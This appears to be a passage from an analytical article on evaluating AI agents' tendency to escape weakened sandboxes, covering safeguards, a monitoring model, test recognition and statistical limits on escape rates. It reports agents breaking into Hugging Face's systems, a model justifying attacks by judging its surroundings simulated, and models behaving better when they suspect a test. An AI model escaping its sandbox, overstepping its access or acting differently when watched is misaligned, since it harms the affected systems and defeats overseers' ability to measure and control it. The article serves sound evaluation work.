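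OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and its report calls the product ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. The prompt and the harness changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. A ratio also doesn't show how much risk is left. Falls from 50% to 0.5% and from 1% to 0.01% are both hundredfold reductions, but a company running 10,000 agents would expect 50 incidents after the first and one after the second.

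OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, on records of the Hugging Face attack. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

A test without these safeguards can greatly overstate how often customers would see a model break into systems. It is still the right test for a model in research, which may run without them for months, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. It also matters to outside developers, who build agents on the same models and write their own prompts, some without any instructions about boundaries. Evaluators who publish a rate should state which instructions and safeguards were in place, and ideally give the rate with and without them.

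Instructions that work in a short test may become less effective or fail during a long real task. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions as a run went on. In Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the rules lost much of its effect within a few turns.

### Restraint or recognition

A model might stay in a weakened sandbox because it respects the boundary or because it suspects a test. The scenarios in Siren combine a way out of the sandbox, something valuable outside it and a reason to hurry, which a model trained on a wide range of text might find suspicious. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 says it suspects a test more often than other recent Claude models do, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

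Direct evidence shows that this model reacts to signs of a test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In peralice's small experiment, telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark cut its rate of taking a forbidden shortcut to about a fifth of what it had been. If recognizing a test reduced Mythos 5.2's use of outside material by the same factor in every scenario, its rate without recognition would be about 15%, much worse than the published 3.1% but still well below Mythos 5's 39%.

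For recognition to explain the whole improvement, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise about 92% of the scenarios, behave perfectly in all of those, and behave as badly as Mythos 5 in the rest. This isn't impossible, since in one of AISI's evaluations it considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs. But considering the possibility is much weaker than believing it, and perfect behaviour in every recognised run is a strong assumption.

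A comparison between two other models also suggests that recognition is only part of the explanation. According to cheema, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored almost the same on Anthropic's measure of how often recognising a test affected a real choice. In Siren, however, Opus 5.5 misused outside material in at most 1.6% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. Better training seems the likelier reason for most of this gap, although the recognition figures come from another set of tests and the models' recognition may have differed more in Siren.

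Recognizing a test can also raise the rate at which a model leaves its sandbox. Mythos 5 justified some of its real attacks by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. It may have done the same in the weakened sandboxes. If so, its 39% rate would partly reflect a belief that nothing there mattered, and the improvement in the later models would look larger than it was.

An evaluator could separate these explanations better by making the weakness look more like an ordinary mistake, or by rerunning the same scenarios with recognition suppressed inside the model. A rate that stayed at 3% under both changes would be much more convincing than one measured under a single set of conditions.

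### What zero escapes can rule out

Even a model that never recognises a test can look safer than it is if there are too few runs. An agent that never leaves in *n* independent runs could still have a true rate of leaving of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, which is about 1% for 300 runs. At that rate, an agent would leave about 100 times in 10,000 runs, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents around the time of the Hugging Face attack. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs in which the agent never left.

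By the same calculation, a model that showed no misaligned use in 1,700 scenarios could still have a true rate of nearly 0.2%. But Siren's scenarios are not independent, because they reuse the same 26 sandboxes. If a model always reacted the same way to a given sandbox, whatever the task, the 1,700 scenarios would contain only 26 independent results, and the true rate could be as high as about 11%. The actual upper limit presumably lies between these two figures. Evaluators would learn more from adding new kinds of sandbox than from adding tasks to the existing ones.

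Testing more scenarios cannot show how often a model would escape in ordinary use, where most tasks offer no incentive to escape and most sandboxes have no obvious weakness. Anthropic cautions that Siren's rates are not real-world probabilities and that its mitigations do not replace repairing the sandbox. To predict incidents, a company also needs to know how often its agents come across a usable weakness. If that happens in one run in 1,000, and a model exploits the weakness 3% of the time, it would escape about three times in 100,000 runs. A hidden flaw in a service that every agent uses could suddenly expose nearly every run to a usable weakness, without any change in the model.
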